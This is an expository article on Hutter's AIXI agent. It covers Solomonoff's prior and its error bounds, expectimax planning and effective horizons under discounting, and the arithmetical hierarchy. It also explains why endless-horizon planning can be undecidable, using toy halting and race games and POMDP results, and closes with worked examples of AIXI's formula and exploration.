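# AIXI's planning horizon and the cost of solving games without end

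## Prediction, planning and computability before AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe what an agent with unlimited computing power should do in an environment it knows nothing about. It combines two older ideas, Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction and exhaustive planning. Solomonoff's method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In exhaustive planning, the agent considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

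No computer can run AIXI exactly. Part of the difficulty is prediction, and part may be planning, because the agent may have to look ahead indefinitely, like a player in a game with no final move. How much this endless horizon adds to the difficulty depends on how one defines long-run reward, and the definitions rest on ideas older than AIXI.

### Actions, percepts and the tree of futures

Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents learning from reward, describes an agent's situation as a cycle. At each time step the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history.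 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The next percept may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago, so in general the agent has to keep the whole history.

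If the agent knows the environment, as a backgammon player knows the rules and the odds of the dice, it only has to find the best policy. It can do this with expectimax, a variant of minimax, the classic method of chess programs. Minimax builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the final positions and works backwards, keeping the highest score at the player's nodes and the lowest at the opponent's. Expectimax replaces the opponent with chance. It takes the maximum over actions at the agent's nodes and the average over percepts, weighted by their probabilities, at the environment's nodes.

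In a simple two-step example, a machine has two buttons, A and B, and gives a reward of 1 or 0 after each press. On the first press, A gives 1 with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. On the second press, each button gives 1 with probability 0.5, except that B's probability rises to 0.9 if the first press was B and gave 1.

Expectimax starts at the bottom, with the second press. After A, the best second press is worth 0.5 whatever the first one paid. After B it is worth 0.9 if B paid and 0.5 if it did not. One level up, pressing A first is worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and pressing B first is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.2. The right first press is B, although an agent that looked only one step ahead would press A. (Minimax would rate both buttons at 0, since an opponent in control of the payments would never pay.) In symbols, with a for actions, e for percepts, r for the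 reward in each percept and ν for the environment's probabilities, the calculation is

max(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) (r₁ + r₂) × ν(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂),

and a longer plan simply adds more pairs of max and Σ.

The tree for the two buttons has 16 leaves, one for each sequence of action, percept, action, percept. With two actions and two percepts, each further step multiplies the number of leaves by four, so a tree of depth m has 4^m leaves. There are about a million at depth 10 and about a trillion at depth 20. A computer that checks a billion leaves per second would take about 18 minutes at depth 20 and more than 36 years at depth 30. The tree grows faster when there are more possible percepts. If each percept is a single byte, with 256 possible values, a tree of depth 10 has about 10^27 leaves.

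Leike and Hutter (2015) remark in *On the Computability of AIXI* that unlimited computing power would make games such as chess and Go trivial, because a program could expand the entire game tree. This works only if the program knows the rules and the tree has finite depth.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

Without a last step, expectimax has no leaves to start from, and the sum of rewards may be infinite. For example, a policy that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 1 at every second step both have infinite totals, so comparing the totals doesn't show which policy is better. One remedy is to set a lifetime m, the last step at which rewards count. The other is discounting, which gives later rewards smaller weights whose sum is finite.

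Leike's definition of a discount function covers both fixed lifetimes and discounting. The function assigns each time step t a non-negative weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. A lifetime of m steps is the special case in which the weights are zero after step m. The value of a policy at step t is the expected sum of its weighted future rewards, divided by Γₜ, the sum of the weights from step t onwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value.

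Since the weights have a finite sum, what lies far enough ahead must carry little of it. The effective horizon measures how far is far enough. For a chosen tolerance ε, it is the smallest number of steps k for which

Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε.

*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, explains the effective horizon as how far ahead an agent can plan while still taking into account a share 1 − ε of the available return (the discounted sum of future rewards).

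Geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, sets γₜ = γ^t for some constant γ below 1. The ratio Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ then equals γ^k, so the effective horizon is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, and rewards beyond it carry less than 1% of the total weight. The horizon is very sensitive to γ, shrinking to 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and growing to 4,603 at γ = 0.999. The tolerance ε matters much less. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% at γ = 0.99 only moves the horizon from 459 to 688. Geometric discounting also gives the same effective horizon at every time step, which not every discount function does.

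A planner can ignore rewards beyond the effective horizon with a bounded loss. Leike proves that cutting off the value there changes it by at most ε. Since no reward exceeds 1, the rewards after the cut can add at most the sum of the weights after the cut, which is at most a share ε of the whole. An agent can therefore run expectimax on a finite tree and lose at most ε compared with the best policy for the endless future. The definition has not changed since, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses it with the same error bound.

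Discounting turns an endless planning problem into a finite one, provided that the agent knows the environment, can calculate its probabilities and accepts a small loss. The finite problem can still be infeasible, since the tree for 459 steps with two actions and two percepts has about 10^276 leaves. Discounting helps less if the agent insists on the exact best action, because two actions may be equal in value or differ by less than any tolerance the agent has tried so far.

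### Solomonoff's method of prediction

An agent that does not know its environment has to predict percepts from experience. AIXI's method for this grew out of the simpler task of predicting the next symbol in a sequence without acting on anything. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed assigning probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them. Such a machine is an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program. The paper contained few rigorous results. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which gave the proposal its standing, followed in 1978.

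Imagine that coin flips supply the machine's program, one flip per bit. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. The flips spell out a particular program p with probability 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, avoids double counting by including a program in the sum only if it would no longer produce the string without its last bit. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. A string of a million zeros therefore gets a high probability for its length, because a short loop prints it, whereas a million coin flips typically have no program much shorter than themselves. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the rule of thumb that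 M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of its shortest description.

After the string x, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Programs whose output conflicts with x drop out of both sums, and the others keep their relative weights. For example, after the data 0101010101, one program might continue repeating 01 forever, while another might print only ones. If the shortest program of the first kind is ten bits shorter than the shortest of the second, it has 1,024 times the weight, and its prediction of a 0 dominates.

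The probabilities of the two continuations, M(x0) and M(x1), add up to slightly less than M(x), however. Hutter explains why in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, written shortly before his first work on AIXI. Some programs print x and then stop, or go on computing for ever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but towards neither M(x0) nor M(x1). A probability assignment whose continuations may add up to less than the whole is called a semimeasure. If M(x) is 0.10, M(x0) is 0.06 and M(x1) is 0.03, the missing 0.01 amounts to a 10% chance that nothing follows x. For pure prediction, the gap is easy to close by rescaling the two continuations so that they add up to the whole, as both Solomonoff and Hutter do. In the example, this gives 0 a probability of two thirds and 1 a probability of one third. For an agent that collects rewards, the treatment of the gap can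 affect the value of a policy.

The convergence theorem, as Solomonoff restates it, bounds the error in the prior's predictions. Suppose a computable rule, possibly with a random element, generates the sequence, and let K be the length in bits of the rule's shortest description. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities that the rule and the normalised prior give to a 1, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence is at most about 0.35 K, however much data there is. If K is 1,000, the expected total is below roughly 350, so the expected average over the first million symbols is less than 0.0004.

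Leike gives a bound on the total number of errors when a program of length |p| prints a deterministic sequence. Predicting with the prior then leads to at most about 1.4 |p| errors. For a 100-bit program, the limit is about 140 errors, however long the sequence is.

Even a predictor that knows the true rule makes mistakes on random sources, so the Solomonoff predictor is fairly judged against that informed predictor. Hutter shows that if the informed predictor makes E errors, the Solomonoff predictor makes fewer than H + √(2EH) additional errors, where H is at most about 0.69 K plus a constant. With K = 100, and ignoring the constant, that is at most about 1,250 additional errors when the informed predictor makes 10,000, and about 11,800 when it makes a million. The bound on additional errors thus falls from about 12% of the informed predictor's errors to about 1%.

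These guarantees are strong for such a weak assumption, but they bound only the total error, not when errors occur. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are small and then suddenly gets linguistics questions. A rule that covers both subjects has a longer description than a rule for algebra alone, so K is larger and the bound allows a new run of errors. The constants also depend on the choice of universal machine. Leike notes that this dependence can be large enough to rule out any guarantee for a fixed finite time that holds for all machines. He adds that on a computable sequence, the probability that the prior assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function would.

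### Degrees of uncomputability

No program can calculate M(x) exactly, and the reason goes back to the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding, for any program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose a program H could decide this in every case. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". H therefore gives the wrong output for D, so no such H exists.

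A program can still approximate the answer to the halting problem. It starts with the estimate 0, for "no", runs the program in question, and switches to 1, for "yes", if that program stops. The estimates never fall, and they end at the right answer. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it in this way, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. A function is computable if a program can output its value to any requested precision and then stop. The halting estimates don't meet this stricter condition because there is no general way to tell whether a current 0 is final.

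To estimate whether program p stops while program q runs forever, we can run both programs and start with an estimate of 0. The estimate rises to 1 if p stops and falls back to 0 if q also stops. It changes at most twice before settling on the right answer, but it can move in both directions. A function is limit computable if some program's estimates eventually settle on the right answer, even if we can't tell when they have. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which the user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the program has run for long enough.

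The arithmetical hierarchy classifies such problems by how many alternating blocks of "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀) their definitions need in front of a property that a program can check. Σ marks problems with a definition that begins with ∃, Π marks those with one that begins with ∀, and Δ marks those with both. The subscript gives the number of blocks.

| Level | Form | Example | What a program can do |
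|---|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰₁ (computable) | both Σ⁰₁ and Π⁰₁ | Does p stop within 1,000 steps? | Answer and stop |
| Σ⁰₁ | ∃k | Does p stop? | Confirm a yes |
| Π⁰₁ | ∀k | Does p run for ever? | Confirm a no |
| Δ⁰₂ (limit computable) | both Σ⁰₂ and Π⁰₂ | Does p stop while q runs for ever? | Settle on the answer without notice |
| Σ⁰₂ | ∃k ∀l | Is there an input on which p runs for ever? | In general, not even settle |
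| Π⁰₂ | ∀k ∃l | Does p stop on every input? | In general, not even settle |

The scheme also classifies real-valued functions, using the question of whether f(x) is greater than a given fraction q. The function is lower semicomputable if that question is Σ⁰₁ and limit computable if it is Δ⁰₂. Beyond Δ⁰₂, an ordinary computer is not enough even with unlimited time, and one has to imagine a machine with a halting oracle, a device that reports whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter therefore require any ideal of a perfect agent to be at least limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical work. This requirement is weak, because a limit computable ideal may take longer to settle than any computable bound allows.

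Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, determine how computable the prior M is. M(x) is lower semicomputable, which means that a computer can approximate it from below. The computer runs all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and adds 2^(−|p|) to a total when the output of a program p has covered the whole of x. The total never falls and approaches M(x), but another program may always be about to add to it, so the computer cannot tell how close the total is.

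Their proof that M is not computable is by contradiction. If a program could calculate M, another program could use it to print, at every step, a symbol to which M gives a probability of at most one half. After t steps, M would give the printed string a probability of at most 2^(−t). But the printing program has some fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and it alone contributes 2^(−1,000) to M at every step. These bounds contradict each other by step 1,001. The proof involves no actions, rewards or horizon, so this part of the difficulty comes from learning alone.

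The next-symbol probability M(x1)/M(x) is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. The estimates of its numerator and denominator both rise as the computation runs, so their ratio can move either way. For example, estimates of 0.02 and 0.04 give a ratio of 0.5. If the computation then finds new programs for x0 that raise the denominator to 0.08, the ratio falls to 0.25. If it next finds programs for x1 that add 0.03 to both, the ratio rises to about 0.45. Both estimates converge and M(x) is never zero, so the ratio also converges and is limit computable.

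The Solomonoff prior's probability for the next symbol is not lower semicomputable. Leike gives a proof that he credits to Tom Sterkenburg. If a program could approximate next-symbol probabilities from below, another program could search for a continuation after which the estimate for 0 has reached one half, write it down, add a 1, and repeat forever. The resulting string would be computable, so the prior's probability for the correct next symbol would have to approach 1 along it. But that probability is at most one half at every added 1, which is a contradiction. So although a Solomonoff predictor can keep improving its probabilities for as long as it runs, no program can compute error margins for them that shrink to zero.

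## Why a game with no last move can be undecidable, even when its rules are known

Part of AIXI's difficulty comes from learning, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable even without actions or rewards. To see what endless play adds, suppose the agent already knows its environment completely, for instance as a program that calculates the probability of every percept, and only has to plan. Some planning problems of this kind are still undecidable, which means no program answers every instance correctly. Whether a problem is undecidable depends on how the agent adds up its rewards and whether it must find the exact optimum.

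### Forcing a win and holding out for ever

In one kind of game without a last move, an attacker tries to reach a target position and a defender tries to avoid it forever. Each has finitely many legal moves at every turn, and no rule ends the game. If the attacker can force the game to the target, she can do so within some fixed number N of moves, whatever the defender does.

This follows from König's lemma, that every infinite tree with finite branching has an infinite path (Cenzer and Remmel, 2017, *Effectively Closed Sets*). The games that can arise when the attacker follows a given winning strategy form a tree, in which each branch ends when it reaches the target. If the branches had no maximum length, the tree would be infinite and would contain an infinite path. That path would be a game in which the attacker follows her winning strategy but never reaches the target, which is a contradiction.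 So the tree is finite, and its longest branch gives N.

A program can therefore search for a forced win at depth 1, then at depth 2, and so on, and it will find one by depth N, even though N isn't known in advance. This argument depends on there being finitely many legal moves at each position. If the defender could open by naming any whole number, and the target then came up after that many moves, the attacker would always win, but no fixed N would cover every opening.

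If the defender can hold out forever, the search finds no win at any depth, but finding none within a million moves doesn't rule out a win one move later. In a game with finitely many positions, the search can still stop, because an attacker who can force a win can do so in no more moves than there are positions. With infinitely many positions, there is no such limit. For example, if each position includes the whole memory of a running program, each move advances the program by one step, and the attacker wins when the program halts, then deciding whether the attacker wins is the halting problem.

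A defender may be able to hold out forever, but not by following a program. Cenzer and Remmel report that for some trees with infinite paths, a program can calculate the tree, but no program can calculate any of its infinite paths. A defender who must climb such a tree without reaching a dead end can survive, but no program can choose his moves for him. By a theorem of Kreisel and Shoenfield, a halting oracle is enough to calculate one of the paths if a program can calculate a bound on the branches at each node.

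### The halting game

A toy example, not taken from the literature, shows the same difficulty with rewards. The agent knows the code of a program p, which performs one step of its calculation per time step. At the start, the agent makes an irreversible choice between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever. The risky action gives a reward of 1 at every step until p halts, and 0 from then on.

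Suppose the agent tries to maximize its long-run average reward, which is the limit of its average reward over the first n steps as n grows. The safe action gives an average of 1/2. The risky action gives an average of 1 if p runs for ever and 0 if p halts, even if p halts only after a billion steps, because the rewards from finitely many steps don't affect the limit. The risky action is right exactly when p runs for ever, so a program that made the right choice for every p would solve the halting problem. Accepting a small loss doesn't help, because the wrong choice lowers the average by 1/2 whether or not p halts.

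This works only if the choice is binding. An agent that could switch would take the risky payments until the first 0 and then play safe. It would get the best possible average without knowing p.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can choose the better action without knowing whether p ever halts. The first n steps carry 1 − 0.99^n of the total weight, so the risky action is worth that much if p halts after n steps. This is about 0.495 for n = 68 and 0.5002 for n = 69, while the safe action is worth 0.5. The agent therefore runs p for 69 steps before choosing. If p completes all 69, the risky action is better whatever happens later, and if p halts earlier, the safe action is better.

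A more patient agent needs a longer run, 693 steps at a discount factor of 0.999 and 6,932 at 0.9999. For any given p, a sufficiently patient agent makes the same choice as one that maximises the long-run average. But no program can calculate from p how patient the agent must be, because running p for a short time would then solve the halting problem.

### The race game

Discounting doesn't help an agent that must find the exact best action, as a variation on the toy example shows. The agent now knows two programs, p and q, and again makes one binding choice. Action A gives a single reward of 1 when p halts, and action B gives a single reward of 1 when q halts. Earlier rewards weigh more, so the agent should choose the action whose program halts first. If neither program halts, both actions are worth 0, so either is optimal.

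No program can get every case right, even though this looks easier than the halting problem because the agent may give either answer when both programs run for ever. Suppose a program S always outputs A or B, and outputs A whenever p halts first and B whenever q halts first. Using the same kind of self-reference as in the proof for the halting problem, we can write p and q so that each runs S on the pair (p, q). p halts if S outputs B and loops for ever if S outputs A, and q does the reverse. S is then wrong about this pair either way, because only q halts if S outputs A and only p halts if S outputs B. Any program that is right about every race with a winner must therefore fail to answer for some other pairs.

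For any fixed pair of programs p and q, the right policy is trivially computable, since it is either "always A" or "always B". But no algorithm can find the right policy for every pair. A single environment can include all the pairs by using coin flips to encode p and q in the agent's first observations, before it has to choose. A program can calculate all the probabilities in this environment, and the agent knows them, but no computable policy is optimal after every history.

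The race game also provides a tree that has infinite paths, though no program can compute one. All pairs of programs are numbered, and the defender writes A or B for each pair in turn. He loses as soon as running the races for as many steps as he has written letters shows that an earlier letter was wrong. Each infinite path is therefore an endless list of letters without mistakes.

An agent that accepts a small loss again needs only a finite run. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at step n adds 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) to the value, an amount below 0.001 from step 231 on. If the agent tolerates a loss of 0.001, it runs both programs for 230 steps and backs whichever has halted first. If neither has halted, it picks either action and loses at most 0.001. For a tolerance of 0.0001 it needs 459 steps, and no finite number is enough for a tolerance of zero.

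The exact answer is limit computable, though. A program can start with the answer A and switch to B if q halts first, changing its answer at most once. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) prove that for every known, computable environment with discounted rewards, an optimal policy is limit computable and a policy that is optimal up to a chosen tolerance is computable. They attribute the difference to ties, because finding out that two actions are equally good is harder than choosing one of them. Their theorem requires the discount weights to have a finite sum, so it doesn't cover the long-run average that makes the halting game undecidable.

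### Endless play with visible states

In both toy games, the environment contains programs with unlimited memory. Most research on planning deals with much smaller environments. In a Markov decision process, the environment is always in one of finitely many states, and the agent sees which one. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

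Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied three versions of the problem of computing an optimal policy: a fixed number of steps, endless play with discounting, and endless play for the long-run average. Earlier work had solved all three in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that all three are also complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which makes it unlikely that a computer with many parallel processors could solve them much faster.

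Endless play causes no great difficulty when the agent can see the current state, even without discounting. The past then has no further bearing on the future, so a fixed table with one action for each state is enough. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 such tables. For a fixed number of steps, the agent can work backwards and store one value per state and step. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), this takes time of order K⁴ if the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K. For K = 100, that is about 100 million operations, whereas the full expectimax tree would have 10^400 leaves.

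Problem size here means the length of a complete list of states and probabilities. A short set of rules can describe a very large process, since 30 yes-or-no variables give over a billion states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves that for some very compact descriptions, no polynomial-time method can find the optimal policy.

### Hidden states and a fixed number of steps

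Planning becomes much harder if the agent can't see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent only receives observations that depend on the state and may not identify it. The agent still knows all the probabilities, so it can calculate a belief, which is a probability for each state given the history. Two histories that end with the same observation can lead to different beliefs and call for different actions, so the agent can no longer rely on its latest observation alone.

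For a fixed number of steps, the standard question is whether some policy achieves a given expected sum of rewards. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete when states are hidden. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Expectimax stays within that memory limit if the number of steps is not too large. The tree may have 10^276 leaves, but a program can search it one branch at a time and store only the current branch.

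Nobody has proved that such problems need exponential time, but most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time method exists. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that an agent most likely can't act optimally with polynomial time and memory during play, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Leike and Hutter cite a result that the threshold question remains PSPACE-complete even when actions only gather information and never change the hidden state.

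Some restrictions make the problem easier. If there are no observations, it is NP-complete, because a policy is then a list of actions whose value a computer can check quickly. If the agent must use a policy with a short description, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best one in NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. All these problems are decidable, since a fixed number of steps leaves only finitely many policies to compare.

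### Hidden states without a last step

Without a last step, even the question of whether some policy has a value above a given number is undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 and published a longer version in 2003. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, their result holds for all the main ways of judging a policy, including discounted rewards and long-run averages, and for agents that receive no observations.

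The proof relies on probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word letter by letter, moving between states at random with probabilities that depend on the letter. The emptiness problem asks whether any word leads to an accepting state with at least a given probability. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs that no program can decide this. The automaton amounts to a POMDP without observations, in which the letters are the agent's actions. The agent learns nothing along the way, so it may as well choose the whole word in advance.

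A few states are enough for this because the agent's belief consists of real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. For example, a machine might be either on or off and have two buttons. If the machine is on, button 0 turns it off with probability 1/2. If it is off, button 1 turns it on with probability 1/2. If x is the probability that the machine is on, button 0 changes x to x/2 and button 1 changes it to x/2 + 1/2. Starting with the machine off (x = 0), the presses 1, 1, 0 change x to 1/2, then 3/4, then 3/8. In binary, 3/8 is 0.011, and the digits after the point are the three presses, latest first.

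A machine with more states can hold two such numbers, U and V, and compare them. It can then encode the Post correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about cards with a word on the top half and a word on the bottom half. The player must lay one or more cards in a row, with repetitions allowed, so that the top and bottom halves spell the same text. With the cards 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, laying the first, third, second and third cards spells 101110011 on both halves. Other sets of cards have no solution, and no program can determine for every set whether a solution exists.

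In a simplified version of the proof, each button adds the two words of one card to U and V, in a code that gives different texts different numbers. The machine accepts with probability

¼(1 − U²) + ¼(1 − V²) + ½UV = ½ − ¼(U − V)².

(For example, it can produce U² as the chance that two independent copies are both on.) The probability reaches ½ only if U = V, so a winning sequence of presses exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote uses special cases of the same puzzle to build a single automaton, with seven states and five letters, for which the problem is undecidable. Only the probabilities of the starting states vary between instances.

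### When approximation helps

The comparison of U and V depends on tiny differences. If the two numbers first differ in the hundredth binary digit, the machine's probability of accepting falls short of ½ by less than 10^−60. An agent that tolerates small errors can ignore this gap, but allowing such errors makes the problem decidable only for some definitions of long-run reward.

| What the agent maximises in a POMDP | Is the value above a given number? | Value up to a chosen error |
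|---|---|---|
| Reward over a fixed number of steps | Decidable | Computable |
| Discounted reward | Undecidable | Computable |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | Not computable |
| Probability of ever reaching a target | Undecidable | Not computable |

For discounted rewards, the agent can again cut off the future at the effective horizon and solve the finite problem. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that this works even if an opponent chooses some of the environment's probabilities within known limits. By computing ever finer approximations, a program can confirm that the value is above or below a given number. It runs forever without an answer only when the two are exactly equal.

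A problem can be computable but still impractical to solve. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) presents two algorithms for agents that face several possible POMDPs, and these would also give approximate values for discounted rewards. The paper reports that the faster algorithm solved instances with horizons of up to seven steps, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 calls for hundreds.

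Without discounting, the true value can depend entirely on rewards in the distant future, and a finite search may never come close to it. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) discuss the probability of ever reaching a target, which Madani, Hanks and Condon showed no algorithm can approximate for all POMDPs. A 1989 construction by Condon and Richard Lipton implies that no program can even tell values above 2/3 from values below 1/3, so exact ties can't explain the difficulty. In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009), Lipton describes the underlying result as a proof that randomness can turn a weak model of computation into one that can compute anything.

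Problems about the long-run average can also be undecidable. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, study how hard it is to decide whether a POMDP's value is at least x + ε or at most x − ε, given that one of the two is true. Earlier work had shown this to be undecidable even without observations. They prove that it is exactly as hard as the halting problem. For every ε, some policy with a finite memory comes within ε of the best average, so a program can go through all such policies one by one and calculate their averages. If the value is at least x + ε, the program will eventually find a policy that proves it, but if the value is at most x − ε, the search never ends.

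Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that the long-run average equals the limit of the discounted values as the agent becomes more patient. A program can approximate each discounted value, but it has no way to determine how much patience is enough, just as in the halting game.

Goals that depend on what happens infinitely often, such as returning to a target again and again, can be harder still. Chatterjee and colleagues note that even deciding whether some policy achieves such a goal with probability 1 can be Σ⁰₂-complete, one level above the halting problem. In some examples, a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1, while every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0.

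Some problems of endless play without discounting can still be solved. Fijalkow and colleagues list several positive results, including that a program can decide whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1. It can also approximate the best probability of avoiding a set of bad states for ever. Other results assume limits on what the environment can hide. In a "revealing" POMDP, the agent is certain to learn the exact state at some point. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) shows that approximating the long-run average in these POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete, so it is always possible but takes exponential time in the worst case.

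Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs in which an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. They give an algorithm that approximates the probability of reaching a target to any precision. These POMDPs include cases where the agent sees the state of its surroundings but doesn't know which of finitely many environments it is in, and has a prior probability for each. The agent stays in the same environment throughout, so it can't lose what it has learned about which one it is in.

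## AIXI as Hutter defined it, 2000 to 2005

AIXI runs expectimax with probabilities from a version of the Solomonoff prior that takes the agent's actions into account. Hutter published the first definition in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He used the Greek letter ξ (xi) for these probabilities and called the agent AIξ. In a footnote, he suggested that readers say "aixi" and write AIXI.

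### The universal mixture

AIXI isn't given its true environment, which Hutter calls μ, so it starts with a class of candidate environments and gives each a weight. The class contains every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate them from below. A percept's probability may depend on the whole history and the latest action, but not on future actions. As with the Solomonoff prior, the probabilities of the possible percepts may add up to less than 1.

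AIXI admits more than the environments with computable probabilities that add up to exactly 1, because no program can list all of those without also listing others. Hutter proves that a program can list the larger class. The program goes through all procedures that produce rising estimates of probabilities and repairs those that don't describe an environment. If the estimates for the percepts after some history add up to more than the estimate for the history itself, the program keeps an earlier set of estimates that fits.

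The universal mixture is the weighted sum of all these environments' probabilities:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), summed over all environments ν in the class.

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still defines AIXI with this class, whereas *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses "AIXI" for the best policy under a mixture of any countable class of environments with positive weights.

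Hutter also gives a second form of ξ, which sums over programs. Each program q reads the agent's actions, deterministically prints a percept after each one, and has weight 2^(−|q|). The sum also covers random environments, because a program can contain a list of coin flips or dice throws. A dice game corresponds to many programs with the same rules and different lists of throws, and the combined weights of these programs give the throws their probabilities. The two forms of ξ agree up to a constant factor.

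### The formula

At step k of a lifetime of m steps, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−|q|),

where the last sum covers every program q that answers the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce the percepts in one complete course of events, from the first action to step m. The first k − 1 steps are the actual history, so the sum excludes any program that conflicts with what the agent has seen. The bracket contains only the rewards from step k onwards, since no action can change earlier ones. The alternating sums and maxima then carry out expectimax from step m back to step k. The argmax at the front returns the best action instead of its value.

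Under the formula, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards up to step m, assuming that it will also take the best available action at every later step. The expectation weights each possible future by the total weight of the programs that produce it.

The surviving programs' weights don't add up to 1, so a true average would divide by their sum. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, leaves out the division because it would scale every action's score by the same factor. He breaks ties by taking the first option in alphabetical order.

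The formula needs no separate rule for learning. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns by eliminating programs that become inconsistent with the history, as in Solomonoff's method.

Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite lifetime, so this version of AIXI doesn't play an endless game. Its tree of possible actions and percepts has a finite depth, and the mixture over environments is the only uncomputable ingredient. He says he limited the lifetime mainly because the best policy may not approach a limit as the lifetime grows, not to make the policy computable. He has in mind an agent that lives for about 2^32 steps (roughly four billion). Each action and its percept together take about 2^16 bits, so there are about 2^65,536 possible pairs. Such an agent practically never sees the same thing twice, so it can't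 rely on a table of what worked before in each situation.

### How the lifetime decides whether the agent explores

A small example, not taken from Hutter's papers, illustrates the formula. The agent has two actions, L and R, and its mixture contains only two environments. L gives a reward of 0.6 per step in both. R always gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The environments have weights 2/3 and 1/3, the ratio for descriptions that differ in length by one bit. The agent can learn which environment it is in only by trying R, and one try is enough.

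If the agent lives for one step, L is worth 0.6 and R only 1/3. If it lives for two steps, playing L twice gives 1.2. Playing R first gives 1 + 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 + 0.6 with probability 2/3, because the agent switches to L if R gives 0. The expected total is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 1.07, so L is still better. The same calculation for longer lifetimes gives the following values.

| Lifetime | Always L | R first, then the better action | Best first action |
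|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | L |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.07 | L |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | Either |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.53 | R |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.93 | R |

Playing L first and R later is never the best plan, because trying R later gives up as much reward as trying it first and leaves fewer steps in which to use the result. The environments and their weights are the same in every row, so whether the agent explores depends only on its lifetime. An agent with a lifetime of two steps will never find out what reward R gives, however good its predictions are.

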